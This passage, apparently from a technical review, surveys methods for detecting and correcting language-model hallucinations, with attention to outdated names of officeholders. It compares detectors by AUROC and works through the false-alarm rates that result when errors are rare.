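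A model can judge claims less accurately with poor evidence than with none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims. It was right 87% of the time with evidence known to be relevant, 81% with no evidence, and 38% with evidence found by an automatic search. The search ranked texts by the words they shared with the claim, so a modern search engine should do better. On a second set of 55 claims, the drop was much smaller, from 69% without evidence to 60% with the search results. The model's 81% score without evidence also means that it could judge most of the first set from memory, which it could not do for a minister appointed last week. The study did not specifically test outdated pages.

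Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. *EAVer* (2026) reduces this by grouping related claims, reusing evidence, and searching only when the checking model is not confident enough to decide. It used about 80% fewer searches than the rival method that used the fewest, and was more accurate than the best search-based method on both of its long-text tests. But if the checking model's training ended before Merz took office, it may confidently approve "Chancellor Scholz" without searching.

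### Accuracy, cost and access

The AUROC figures in this table come from Li and colleagues' question-answering tests and give the range across four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Li and colleagues did not test software that splits text into claims and searches for evidence.

| Method | What the detector needs | Extra work for each answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | The text | Very little | 0.62–0.68 |
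| Checking whether repeated answers contradict the first (SelfCheckGPT) | The text | Several more answers, plus comparisons | 0.63–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | The text; token probabilities for the full version | Several more answers, plus comparisons | 0.59–0.66 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.67–0.76 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers (SAPLMA) | Internal activity | Very little after training | 0.74–0.81 |
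| Probe trained without labels (CCS) | Internal activity | Very little after training | 0.54–0.62 |
| Searching for evidence on each claim | The text and a search engine | Searches and model calls for many claims | Not tested |

Detectors that use a model's internal activity can give the best results, but they don't always work well. In the table, the labelled probe did best and the unlabelled one did worst. On question answering, perplexity often did as well as or better than methods that generate repeated answers, with a fraction of the computation.

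Users of commercial models have fewer options, because they can't read internal activity and may get few token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 methods on GPT-5.4 with seven datasets, and the best method on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. Across the four models they tested, the most consistent method was a classifier trained on token probabilities and agreement. It led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, but the leader's margin was within statistical uncertainty on every dataset. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the subject it will check. The study's test on long documents had only 30 sets of questions, too few to rank the methods.

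### Errors that a different wording can correct

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, after sorting errors by a rephrasing test. They put each question to the model in up to 30 wordings, also varying the instructions and the randomness of word choice. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. If no version produced the right answer and at least one produced an admission of uncertainty, they counted the question as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. About ten wordings were enough for fairly stable labels.

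The study covered only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and used trivia and SimpleQA questions. When the prompt asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction allowing "I don't know", the figure fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Many of the most persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would say it didn't know if the prompt allowed that.

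The next table gives the results for methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, with the "I don't know" instruction included. The last column is the share of flagged errors that the methods then corrected.

| Type of error | Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | Missed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.42 | 36% | 30% |
| Confabulation | 0.42 | 50% | 2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.57 | 31% | 0.4% |

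The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model could express uncertainty, and they missed half of the confabulations. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 23 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any single detector. Among the signs of uncertainty, the model's internal activity was the best for detecting confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than any other approach.

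Kim and colleagues treat a high detector score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, which seems too strict. They label whole questions, so a model can answer "Armin Laschet" without hedging to the original wording, the only one the detectors saw, and still count as expressing uncertainty. A reader would need a detector to flag that answer.

The rephrasing test also works less well for offices than for birthdays. Kim and colleagues take one right answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge. But a model that guesses independently each time among four plausible candidates for mayor has a 94% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries. Real guesses are not independent, so the chance would be lower. Still, the typical semantic illusion in the study produced the right answer in only 13–17% of wordings, which would be hard to tell from luck when there are few candidates.

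The study does not measure stale names, but the two categories suggest when rewording the question might help. If a model's training ended before a handover, its training text lacks the newer name, so rewording should not help and only outside information can correct the answer. If the training text includes both names, a different wording may produce the newer one.

### False alarms when errors are rare

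AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 2% of the names in a set of documents are wrong, and that a detector catches 90% of wrong names and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. For 1,000 names, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right names | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

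Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or about 27%. Real detectors are less accurate than this imaginary one. At the rates Obeso and colleagues report for long text, with 72% of errors caught and 10% of correct items wrongly flagged, only about 13% of the alarms would be right. If 20% of the names were wrong, 64% of that detector's alarms would be right. A detector that does well on a test with many errors can therefore give mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

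Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a program can detect wrong names, because one that never raised an alarm would still be right about 98% of the names in the example. Preiß found something similar with probes meant to locate false facts planted in longer texts. The probes reached up to 96% accuracy but did not mark the false passages precisely, probably because those passages made up so little of the text.

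Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed errors, and allowing more false alarms does not always catch many more errors. When Pawar and colleagues allowed detectors to flag 15% of right answers instead of 5%, the detectors caught substantially more errors on three of their datasets, but hardly any more on the summaries with confusable names.

Whether 27% correct warnings is good enough depends on what happens after a warning. If readers see all 67 warnings, nearly three quarters will be beside correct names, and readers may learn to ignore the warnings. If software looks up the 67 names, it finds 18 of the 20 errors with 67 searches rather than 1,000, provided that the searches return current pages. But this assumes that the detector catches stale names as often as invented ones. A detector based on confidence would miss most stale names, so a developer would do better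 to look up every name that an answer gives for a current officeholder, however confident the model is.
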